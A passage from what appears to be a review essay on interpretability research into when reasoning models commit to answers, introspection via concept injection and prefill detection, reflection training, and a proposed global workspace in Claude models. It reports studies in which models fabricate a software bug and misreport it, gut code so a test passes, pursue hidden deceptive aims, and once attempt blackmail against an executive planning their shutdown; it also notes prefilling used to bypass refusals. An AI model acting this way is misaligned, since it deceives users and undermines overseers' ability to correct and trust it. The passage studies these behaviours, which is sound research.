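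Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) give the most precise estimates of when a model settles on its answer, in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning and recorded its confidence in that answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. When gpt-oss-20b worked on mathematics problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. A Gemma 4 model often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent.

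Every chain of thought has a largest rise in confidence, so the definition would produce a boundary even if confidence had grown in twenty nearly equal steps. The evidence for a real transition is the size of the rise and a test in which Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in the reasoning and made the model answer again. Altering a fifth of the numbers before the boundary left the answer unchanged in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent for numbers after it. So the later text, which often contains hedges and rechecks, had little effect on the answer.

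Boppana and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the task, while Scalena and colleagues emphasize the model. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, where one would expect the most performative reasoning. They also acknowledge that the words they add to force an answer are "a soft intervention", so their results describe what the model would answer if forced at that step.

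### The word about to come and the final answer

A probe that seems to have found a reasoning model's final answer may have found only the option the model is about to name. Reasoning models name the options as they consider them, and just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested how much of a probe's success could come from this.

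In a synthetic task called DecisionDepth, a model reasons through rules or code names to pick one of several candidates. A probe on Qwen3.5-4B could barely detect the final answer until the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe's accuracy was 0.182, about chance. It rose to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, then fell to 0.389 two tokens after the answer appeared.

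Han and colleagues then went to the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, keeping only cases where it had not yet named the right one. From the same activations, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. The first was right 0.966 of the time, against 0.234 for guessing, and the second 0.221 of the time, against 0.186. (Guessing does better on the first task because the correct candidate is never the next one named, which leaves fewer to choose from.) The first probe's advantage over guessing was therefore greater by

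(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 0.575. In Qwen3.5-4B, neither probe succeeded at layer 16. From layer 20 onwards, the next candidate was easy to read, but the final answer was not.

The second probe might have been too weak to find an answer that was there. To check, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to every activation and retrained the probe. It reached 0.975 with the signal at full strength, 0.317 at a tenth of that strength and 0.249 at a thirtieth. So the probe could detect even a fairly weak signal of that kind, but the model may encode its answer in a different form.

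In another setting the order reversed. Han and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Qwen3-8B and used attention probes on all the text so far, as Boppana and colleagues had done. When the next option the model mentioned differed from its final answer, the probe for the final answer beat a baseline of always choosing the most common letter by 0.628, while the probe for the next option beat it by only 0.230. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent, so the probe wasn't simply solving the questions itself.

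The model, the task, the positions and the probe all differed between these experiments, and Han and colleagues don't know which difference reversed the result. They tried to find out by testing two models on both tasks, but their probes for the next candidate failed to train reliably on DecisionDepth. They rightly don't treat this failure as evidence that the information was missing. One plausible explanation is that DecisionDepth has to be worked out step by step. Llama, for instance, did no better than chance when it had to answer at once. A model can often recall the answer to an MMLU question immediately, but on DecisionDepth there may be no final answer to read just before the model names its first wrong candidate.

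An earlier, smaller-scale study by Han and colleagues did not find that the answer could be decoded early. A quarter of the way through the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, their probe predicted the final letter correctly 29.4 per cent of the time, compared with 26.7 per cent for always choosing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5 per cent only at the end. The probe used only the last 64 tokens, which probably matters more than the model's size, because Boppana and colleagues' probe, which could use all the text so far, averaged 64 per cent on the same model.

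Han and colleagues conclude that whether an answer is decodable depends on the target and the protocol, and that decoding it does not by itself show when the model committed to it. They acknowledge that their main results come from correct answers by small models on one synthetic task and one public one. Their experiment with Qwen3-8B supports Boppana and colleagues' measurements, since the final answer was readable early on similar questions and could be separated from the next option. But it doesn't show that the model had decided on the answer by the time it was readable.

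### Steering a decision made before the reasoning

If an early signal is a decision, changing it should change what the model does. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a reasoning model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. They trained linear probes on single activations from Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. In more than 90 per cent of pairs of one case that would end in a tool call and one that would not, the probes ranked the tool-call case higher, using only the activation just before the first word of reasoning. Unlike the linear probe that failed on R1, each probe had to work at only one fixed position.

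The probes did worse about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning and were almost perfect by the end. The probe before the reasoning agreed with the one at the end in over 80 per cent of cases, and in the rest the early "decision" differed from the final one.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then computed a steering vector *v*, the average activation before tool calls minus the average before other replies, and changed the model's activations to

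*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where a positive α pushes towards a tool call and a negative one away from it. They report that this flipped the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, though some of the weakest settings flipped only 2 or 3 per cent. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

The written reasoning often gave a justification for the new behaviour. In one case a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song. With the vector added, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. On one benchmark, they agreed about 58 cases in which the vector had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They classified the reasoning in 53 of these as inventing facts or intentions to support the call.

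These flips show that the direction *v* influences behaviour, but not that the model had decided before it began to reason. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector from activations before the reasoning but applied it throughout the prompt and the reply, so it may have acted during the reasoning or at the moment of the call. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, acknowledge the same problem in similar experiments on models not specially trained to reason. Their vector was active while the model wrote its final answer and may have directly influenced that choice. When they tried the method on a reasoning model, it rarely changed the answer.

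Cox and colleagues also ask whether "pre-committed answer" corresponds to anything distinct inside a model. They think their probes found general concepts, such as "implausible", that are enough to determine the answer in the context of a particular question. Something similar could explain the result about tools. One of the two benchmarks took its no-call cases from requests that the available tools didn't fit. A probe that detected a poor fit would predict the model's behaviour there, and altering that signal would change the behaviour, even if the model made no decision until much later.

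The results in *Why2Speak* (2026) make this explanation more plausible. The paper trained probes on a model that had to decide whether to intervene in a situation. Before the model began reasoning, a probe could identify about half the time which of five kinds of situation the model faced, but the decision was not yet readable. By the end of the reasoning, the decision had become readable, and accuracy on the kind of situation had fallen to about a third.

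### One event, several or none

The methods time different events: when a probe can predict the answer from the activations, when the forced answer stops changing, and when the text reveals the answer. Each event has a definite time once researchers have fixed the probe, the threshold and the rule, so the differences among the results are mostly due to relativity of access, though forcing an answer also causes some disturbance.

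On some tasks, different methods date the model's decision to nearly the same point, so "the moment of decision" describes a single event well enough. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models count how often a digit occurs in a sequence and report whether the total is odd or even. Their probe stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then gave the right answer a probability above 90 per cent. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small models worked on school mathematics problems. When forced to answer after the first step, they gave the right answer in fewer than 5 per cent of the cases they eventually got right.

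On an easy MMLU question, by contrast, the answer may be readable from the activations before the first word of reasoning and apparent in the text only much later. Asking when the model *really* decided, once all these times are known, resembles asking on which day the British Empire learned of the truce. The best time to choose depends on the purpose, as it does when probing a person. Someone who wants to save computing time needs the point after which the answer won't change, while someone monitoring the written reasoning needs to know how far it lags behind the activations.

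One might try to find a privileged moment of decision by letting many copies of the model continue freely from each sentence and counting how many reach the same answer. This avoids the disturbance of demanding an early answer, although Boppana and colleagues consider such resampling too computationally demanding for models as large as theirs. But it would measure how predictable the answer is rather than when the model decides on it. If a model always adds correctly, copies continued from the first word will all reach the same sum, even if none of them has yet added any digits. If a decision is more than predictability, it should be a state that the model is already in and that later shapes its answer.

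Only an intervention can test for such a state, and the attempts so far have mostly failed. Dalton could use probes to tell which digits the model had to carry in an addition, but swapping in activations from a problem with the opposite carry produced the predicted sum in at most 12.5 per cent of cases. Han and colleagues tried to steer the model at the place where it writes its answer, where steering ought to work if the method works at all. None of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from their other steering results.

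They then replaced the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation before another's. The model wrote the second name next in 70.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without any replacement. The next word and the final answer may therefore depend on different things. But Han and colleagues call the test exploratory and note that the activation just before a name is almost certain to affect which name comes next.

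Researchers would first have to validate an intervention by showing that it changes the final answer when applied just before the model writes that answer, and that it leaves unrelated behaviour alone. They could then apply it for a few tokens at an earlier point, remove it, and see how often the final answer still changes. If, from some sentence onwards, this brief change altered the answer but rewriting the later reasoning did not, that would be good evidence that the model was holding an answer from that sentence on and would use it. The same experiment might find two or three separate points with this effect, in which case "the decision" would refer to several events. Or the effect might grow gradually over forty sentences, and then even a more precise intervention would not identify a single sentence at which the model decided.

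## Changing a model's record of its own intentions

Attempts to change a model's decision partway through its reasoning have mostly failed. Researchers have had more success changing what a model later reports about its intentions. When they put a word the model didn't choose into its response and altered its activations from before that word, the model then claimed it had meant to say the word.

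### "Did you mean to say that?"

Software that runs a language model often lets users write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. This is called prefilling. People sometimes use it to get around a model's refusals, and Claude models have become fairly good at disowning prefilled text that is out of character.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used prefilling to study how models distinguish their own words from words someone else supplied. A model read a short sentence, such as "The train arrived precisely on schedule", and had to name the word it thought of. Lindsey replaced the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically called the word an accident.

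A model could give that answer by processing the sentence again and finding that "bread" is an unlikely response, without using any record of what it had been about to say. Or it could use the activations from its first reading, which already contain a prediction of the reply. To find out which, Lindsey changed those activations and left the text alone.

The method is called concept injection. Lindsey recorded the model's activation just before its reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread. Lindsey then ran the conversation again and added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every position in the sentence about the train.

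With the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes said that it had meant the word and invented a reason for why it had come to mind. In one case it then called its own reason bizarre and took the claim back. Across 50 random sentence-word pairs, injection at layers slightly past the middle significantly reduced how often the model disowned the word. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the replies, and those in which Opus 4.1 claimed the word but later took the claim back did not count as disowning it.

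Lindsey included several controls. He injected a different random word to test whether any intervention would have the same effect. Injecting the matching concept into the follow-up question, after the prefilled word, had no similar effect. Lindsey also measured how often the model could still copy out the sentence, because an injection that destroyed the text would prove little.

The experiment covered nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and versions of them trained to avoid refusals. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. But the comparison used whichever layer and strength worked best for each model, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance.

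Accepting a prefilled word and naming an injected one probably depend on different mechanisms. Opus 4.1 was best at naming an injected word when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the model, but injection there did not make it accept the prefilled word. This counts against the explanation that the injection simply made the model more inclined to say "bread", so that the word no longer seemed odd.

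### Rewriting the record after the answer

The injection happens in a new run, in which the concept is present before "bread" appears, although Lindsey calls it retroactive. In an Orwellian revision, the record changes only after the event. To engineer one, researchers have to leave the reply unchanged and then alter what the model stored before it.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, did this with Llama-3.1-70B. They made use of the form in which a transformer stores its past. At each layer, the model computes a key *k* and a value *v* from the activation at each position. A later position computes a query *q*, and the attention step gives it

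Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>,

where *j* runs over the positions so far. The weight *a*<sub>j</sub> is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*<sub>j</sub>/√*d*), *d* is the number of entries in a key, and the weights add up to one. So the keys determine how much a later position takes from each earlier one, and the values determine what it takes. Programs store the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

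Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama that there was a 50 per cent chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, known as a prefill. Llama had to answer a question and then judge whether its reply contained a prefill. They asked it, for example, to think of a food and explain why it found the food interesting. When they started the reply with "Haggis is", Llama detected the prefill.

They then ran a second prompt, which asked Llama to describe haggis, and copied the keys and values for the user's words from that run into the first. The swap worked even when they made it after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. A swap at that point left every activation in the answer unchanged.

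Short prefills reliably triggered detection in five of the eight subjects tested. In those five, Llama's probability of answering "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap, and fell to 0.16 for the question about chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four. In the reverse case, when Llama had chosen its own topic, swapping in the keys and values for a question about a different one led it to judge that its reply had been prefilled. This error occurred in all eight subjects for at least one timing of the swap, but in only five when the swap started at the first token of the reply.

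Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that Llama stores its intended topic at the user's words and later compares it with the answer. But the swap also replaces the record of the question. If later positions retrieve a request to describe haggis, "Haggis is" would be a natural opening whatever Llama had intended to write about. So the experiment shows that the verdict depends on the stored record, but not that the record contains an intention separate from the question. Lindsey's experiment with Claude is better evidence of a separate intention, because it added a representation of the reply and left the question in place.

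Llama's stated reasons for its verdicts are also doubtful. In a sample reply about a colour, with no swap, it correctly reported a prefill and gave as its reason that its first sentence was more poetic than usual. Its instructions were to look for changes in style. But the swap reversed verdicts without changing the answer's wording, so the verdicts can't depend on style alone.

### Whether the model detects its own intentions

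Much of the later research concerns another of Lindsey's experiments, which tests whether the model can detect an injected thought and identify what it is about. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection layer and strength. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that training can directly produce this ability, but leaves the test with prefilled words to future work.

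In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking the model about it, so the model had to rely on stored keys and values. The injection raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the first message included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised that probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The same document made a larger Llama model less accurate.

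The logit lens readings also differed from the Qwen model's output. With the injection, the lens showed the probability of "yes" approaching 100 per cent around layer 60 of 64, then dropping sharply in the last few layers. This is relativity of access, since the lens and the output reflect different stages of the same run.

Critics question what such detection shows. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may notice only that something is unusual. When they used prompts alone to push four open models towards a concept, the models often reported an injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study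 of language model introspection*, cite work by Hahami and colleagues (2025) showing that success on yes-or-no questions comes partly from a general shift towards answering "yes".

These objections are weaker against the test with prefilled words. A model that merely noticed something unusual should become more suspicious after an injection, but injecting the matching concept made Claude less likely to disown the word. The comparison with random concepts also makes a general shift towards "yes" an unlikely explanation.

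Singh and colleagues also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as such. This requirement is harder to meet, because a mechanism could produce the same results without any such representation by comparing the prefilled word with an earlier prediction and triggering an apology when they don't match. Lindsey suggests a mechanism of this kind and acknowledges not having directly shown that the models represent their own states. The "intention" may therefore be only a stored prediction of the reply.

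Models can also react to a prefill without reporting it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that models often went back to their usual answer without mentioning the prefill. In their tests, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35 per cent of prefills that opposed its preferences, with no false alarms.

### What a transformer keeps

In an ordinary run, nothing changes the stored keys and values as Asvin G. and Lindsey did. Later words add new entries and leave the old ones unchanged, so a standard transformer can't carry out an Orwellian revision of its own stored activations. It can form a new interpretation at later positions, and its reports may then depend on the new entries rather than the old ones, but a researcher can still read the old ones.

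Before overwriting the record, researchers can copy the whole state of a run. They can then continue one copy with the overwritten record and another with the original, and ask the model a question in only one of them. Trained probes, lenses and text decoders can read any copy without affecting the run. Nobody can return a person's brain to an earlier state to see what would have happened if no one had asked a question.

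Replaying a run can also show that a content was not there before the model was asked for it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes telling a model to choose secretly among ten numbered options. Every run that reached this point had the same transcript and therefore the same internal state. If one copy later answers "three" and another "eight", neither number was already that run's secret choice. Once a number was in a run's history, about 99 per cent of later branches followed it. This is relativity by disturbance, because the demand for an answer produced the choice. Nobody can replay the same moment for a person who answers "eight" to find out whether the eight was there beforehand.

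Stored activations also carry information about their position. In a similar example from Dennett and Kinsbourne, officials of the British Empire dated their letters, so a commander in Calcutta who heard about the Battle of New Orleans before he heard about the truce could still work out that the truce came first. Dennett and Kinsbourne thought the brain was more likely to work out the order of events by matching up their contents than by dating its signals.

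Models can sometimes use this information to report where someone has altered their activations. Zou and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten labelled positions, or at none, without changing the text. Three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, named the right position in an average of 54, 44 and 66 per cent of injected trials respectively, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The concepts had all worked well in earlier trials. Without an injection, the models correctly answered "none" 89, 63 and 88 per cent of the time.

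In each model, Zou and colleagues found one or two attention heads (components that carry out part of an attention step) that helped select the position. When they redirected these heads to another position, that position became the most common answer, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. The models' reports therefore depend on which part of the record these heads read. A researcher with a saved copy of the record doesn't have to rely on these heads.

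### What replay settles, and what it leaves open

Dennett and Kinsbourne remarked that surgeons could not yet insert false memories. Researchers can now do something close to this in a language model, and they know the true history because they made the change.

Suppose Llama reports that nobody wrote the opening of its answer for it. Someone with only the transcript can't tell whether the report is true, or whether a researcher changed the record before or after the answer. The saved activations distinguish all three cases. The model computed the answer's activations from the altered record if the change came before the answer, and from the original record if it came after.

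This removes the uncertainty about which content was where, and when. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagined a disinformation campaign that had altered every newspaper, videotape and gravestone, so that nobody could tell whether officials had staged a false trial or invented the trial later. A researcher studying a model has an unaltered record. But Dennett and Kinsbourne claimed that such a record would not settle which content the person experienced. They did not say that brains make such a record impossible in principle.

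A complete record of Llama's run doesn't settle this either. Suppose the question ends at position 20, the answer ends at position 120, the swap comes next, and Llama gives its verdict at position 180. Suppose also that Llama is aware of its intentions at some point. If storing an intention is enough for awareness, Llama was aware of the original intention from position 20, and the swap was an Orwellian revision. On Rosenthal's theory, awareness requires a thought about the intention. Asvin G. and Lindsey's results suggest that Llama compares the record with its answer only just before the verdict, so any such thought would probably come after the swap. The swap would then be Stalinesque, because it changed the record before Llama was aware of any intention.

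The two sides could agree on every number in the run, and so could someone who thinks Llama is never aware of anything. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from such experiments.

The saved run is enough to determine whether Llama wrote the opening, because that question is about who produced the words, not what Llama experienced.

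## Training what a model would say if interrupted

Researchers changed Llama's verdict about its own answer by overwriting a stored record. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more lasting change to a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's researchers trained it on what it would say if someone stopped it partway through a task and asked it to reflect, then tested how it behaved when nobody asked it to reflect.

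Counterfactual reflection training trains what a model would say if interrupted. It is based on the view that models reason with representations of words they could say, which are the representations the Jacobian lens picks out. If that is right, changing what a model would say about a situation should also change how it handles that situation.

The researchers took ten thousand tasks that Anthropic uses in training, had Haiku start on each, and cut the transcript at a random turn. In some transcripts the model had already done something undesirable, and in others it had a chance to. They then added a question at the end, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

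Haiku also wrote the answers. The researchers gave it twenty principles from the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude and told it to apply the relevant ones to the task in a reflection of two to four paragraphs. In one transcript, the model had stopped a test from failing by removing most of the code that saved a form, and Haiku called this deceptive in its reflection. The researchers then removed the principles and trained Haiku to write the same reflections without them. They trained it only on the reflections, so it never practised behaving better in the tasks.

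### How much the implanted words explain

Neither of the two tests asked for a reflection. The first used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had looked for software bugs, failed to find any, and edited the source code to create one. Haiku had to continue each transcript with a brief progress summary. Another language model scored the summaries from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real.

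The second test had 100 short role-plays. The instructions gave Haiku a job, such as medical consultant, and a hidden aim, such as promoting traditional remedies over evidence-based medicine. A user then asked an innocent question. Haiku scored 0 for refusing to pursue the aim and telling the user about it, 1 for pursuing it, and 0.5 for doing neither.

After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the Jacobian lens's readouts while Haiku read the test prompts. The researchers chose the words about ethics and reflection whose frequency had increased most, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second, and removed their directions from the activations of both the original and the trained model. Lower scores indicate more honesty.

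| Test | Model | Score | Score with the directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bug | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden aim | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions cut the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so these words seem to account for most of the improvement. In the second, removing them made both models more deceptive and cut the difference only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the training's effect there must come from something else.

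The first test also isn't entirely free of probes, because it includes a request for a progress summary, which is close to a reflection question about what the model has done. The researchers took their readouts from the last 30 positions of the prompt, which probably include that request. The role-plays test uninterrupted behaviour better, because the user asks about something else, and the implanted words explain less there.

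The paper doesn't report comparing the model with one trained on reflections about neutral subjects, or removing random directions in these tests. Thousands of texts about honesty might have made Haiku more honest even if they hadn't been answers to an interruption. Training another copy on the same reflections without the transcripts would help show whether the interruptions mattered.

### Suppressing what the model could report

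The same paper describes what happens when a model loses most of its reportable contents at once. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 across a range of layers. They kept the directions for any words the model was likely to produce next, so that the removal wouldn't simply stop it from saying its answer.

Sonnet still wrote fluently after the researchers removed the directions. Even when they removed them over the widest range of layers, it did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero on questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unaltered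 Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

Removing so much could impair reasoning just by damaging the activations, so a narrower experiment is more informative. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers worked out how the model represented the unspoken intermediate, for example "China". They split this representation into a part built from at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's representation changed the answer to match that concept in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers also held the concept's word directions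 at their original values.

A model can use information in some tasks without using its reportable form. The researchers gave Sonnet passages that never named the language they were written in. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Sonnet then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens's readouts about equally often in every task, whether or not the swap changed Sonnet's response.

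In another experiment, Sonnet continued a text whose lines were about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions and Sonnet answered "46". Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't move the line breaks.

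### What is there before the question

When Sonnet continues the Spanish passage, a representation of "Spanish" is already readable, even though nobody has asked what language the passage is in. If someone does ask, Sonnet's answer depends on a representation of the same kind. This favours relativity of access, because the question seems to reveal something that was already there.

Such a representation can also affect what a model does when nobody asks about it. In one test, Sonnet worked as an e-mail assistant and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while Sonnet was still reading. Sonnet never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but it did in 13 of 180 when the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words. Its suspicion, or at least its representation of those words, was affecting its behaviour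 even though nobody had asked whether it thought the situation was real.

Sonnet, by contrast, put the line length into a reportable form only when a question required it, as it did with the word "adjective" when asked for a part of speech. This is relativity by disturbance for the reportable form of the content. Haiku's reflections probably involve both kinds of relativity. The word "honestly" may be readable in the activations before anyone interrupts, but nothing suggests that several paragraphs about a particular failing test are already there. Haiku presumably works out most of the reflection as it writes.

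Dennett could accept all these results. As a first-person operationalist, he required only that a content affect later behaviour, and the words implanted in Haiku do. The experiments count only against the cruder view that a content doesn't exist until a probe elicits it.

The kind of effect also matters to Dennett. He cited Debner and Jacoby's finding that people could deliberately avoid using a flashed word only if they had been aware of it. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test on Sonnet with 63 prompts, one of which described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Sonnet to name either the country described or a country that was *not* described. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier layers in the range where the readouts make sense hardly affected how well Sonnet could name France, but it made Sonnet about five times as likely to say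 "France" when asked for a different country. So this representation has the kind of influence that Dennett associated with awareness in people, though that doesn't make Sonnet aware of anything.

The Spanish passage is more awkward for him, for the same reason the absent-minded driver is. While Sonnet continues the passage, "Spanish" is ready to influence an answer, but changing it has no effect on the language Sonnet writes in. "Spanish" is therefore famous during this task if readiness is enough, but not if fame requires actual influence, as Dennett insisted in 2001. The researchers can measure how much influence the word has in each task, but they can't determine from this which of the two Dennett should count as fame.

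### Comparisons with the global workspace

The J-space is the small part of an activation that a few word directions can reproduce. *Verbalizable Representations* compares its function to that of the workspace that, according to global workspace theory, the brain uses to broadcast conscious contents. Claude models can report what is in the J-space, bring contents into it when told to, reason with them, and use the same content for many tasks, but most of their processing does not involve the J-space.

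The researchers also found signs of broadcasting. When they switched off the 1 per cent of attention heads that best carried J-space contents between positions, the rate at which Sonnet reported an injected concept fell from 54 to 9 per cent. But its most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent when they switched off random heads.

The researchers take no position on subjective experience, and they acknowledge that a transformer lacks features the theory ascribes to the brain, such as clearly separated specialist systems and signals that loop back within the network. Claude's statements about itself also provide little evidence. Suppressing the J-space made its accounts of its own stream of consciousness flat and mechanical, but it had the same effect on its descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. *J-Space*, an explainer about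 the research, concludes that the results show neither that Claude has subjective experience nor that it lacks it. Anthropic's own summary is less restrained, describing Claude's internals as having organized themselves in a way "reminiscent of our own minds".

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects a range of responses from experts invited by Anthropic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They hold that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, and they say J-space contents have what Dennett calls fame in the brain. That conclusion seems hasty for contents like "Spanish" in the continuation task, which are available but not in use.

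Dehaene and Naccache also stress that Claude, unlike a person, has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations, and no activity that continues without input. They suggested testing it with a task adapted from one in which people seem to need awareness to connect two events separated by a delay. In Claude's version, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with other words in between. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space impairs Claude's prediction of the last word when the gap is long but not when the two words are adjacent.

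In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study possible consciousness in AI distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are specially available for report and reasoning, and they think the evidence for this is strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but aren't convinced, because representations useful for arithmetic, for example, might become available through different mechanisms from those useful for creative writing. The strongest claim is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace. Dennett denies that even people have one official stream, so the weakest claim would be enough for him.

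The harshest criticism comes from the consciousness researcher Erik Hoel, whose *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, in The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that the researchers defined their workspace by what a model can report and that most of their other findings follow from that definition. Hoel also objects that they drew the line between the workspace and the final layers, which prepare the next word, partly after seeing the results. Someone else's analysis of open models, which Hoel calls early and not an exact replication, didn't show the sharp division into three groups of layers that appears in Sonnet 4.5. These points cast doubt on where a workspace begins and ends, or whether other models have one, but they don't explain away the effects of suppressing the J-space in Claude.

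Those effects also don't follow from the definition. Sonnet can use the length of a line without representing it in a reportable form, and it might have handled the unspoken steps of its reasoning the same way. The experiments could have shown this, but they mostly showed that Sonnet represents those steps in a reportable form.

Hoel's objection is more serious for Dennett. The Intrinsic Perspective quotes Dennett as saying that global accessibility doesn't cause consciousness but *is* consciousness. Hoel argues that if this is true, no experiment could refute the theory, because people's reports and the contents it counts as conscious are the same information and can never differ. Dennett would probably agree that they can't differ, since he thinks there is nothing else for the reports to be about. But he would then need an argument for equating consciousness with global accessibility, because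 agreement between reports and accessible contents could not be evidence for it.

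## What would make one reading of an activation the right one

Claude's continuation of a Spanish passage showed that researchers can read a content from a model's activations even when the model isn't using it for the task. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain scans, and philosophers have proposed stricter standards for when a system represents something. If only one reading of an activation met such standards, researchers would have good reason to call it the right one.

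### What decoding leaves open

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise an inference they call the decoder's dictum. According to the dictum, researchers who can decode some information from a pattern of brain activity have strong evidence that the pattern represents it.

Motion is a counterexample. Most cells in MT respond to the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in V1, the primary visual cortex, do. Yet when Seymour and colleagues analysed brain scans, their classifier was right 86 per cent of the time using V1 and 65 per cent using MT. Later work suggests the classifier relied on a bias in V1's responses that has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. Decoding can also fail where a representation exists. Recordings from single cells show that some regions of a monkey's brain strongly represent whose face the monkey is looking at,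 but researchers could not decode this from scans of the same regions.

Part of the problem is that brain scans are coarse, which isn't an issue for interpretability researchers. But Ritchie and colleagues also object that even simple linear classifiers will use any difference that separates the examples, whether or not the brain uses it. That objection applies equally to language models, where a probe for the final answer may detect only the option the model is about to name.

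Successful decoding also doesn't reveal which code a system uses. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from their decimal features. This works because each decimal number corresponds to exactly one binary number, so the decimal features also carry information about the binary representation.

One remedy is to check whether the decoded information correlates with behaviour. Williams and colleagues had people judge the shapes of objects. Classifiers could decode the type of shape from two parts of the visual system, but decoding was better when people answered correctly in only one of them, which suggests that people were using the information there. Ritchie and colleagues think such a correlation is still too weak as evidence, because information the brain doesn't use can vary with information that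 it does. They prefer to test whether the structure of the activity predicts behaviour in detail. For example, people should respond faster when an activity pattern lies further from the boundary between two categories, and experiments have found that they do.

### Information, use and error

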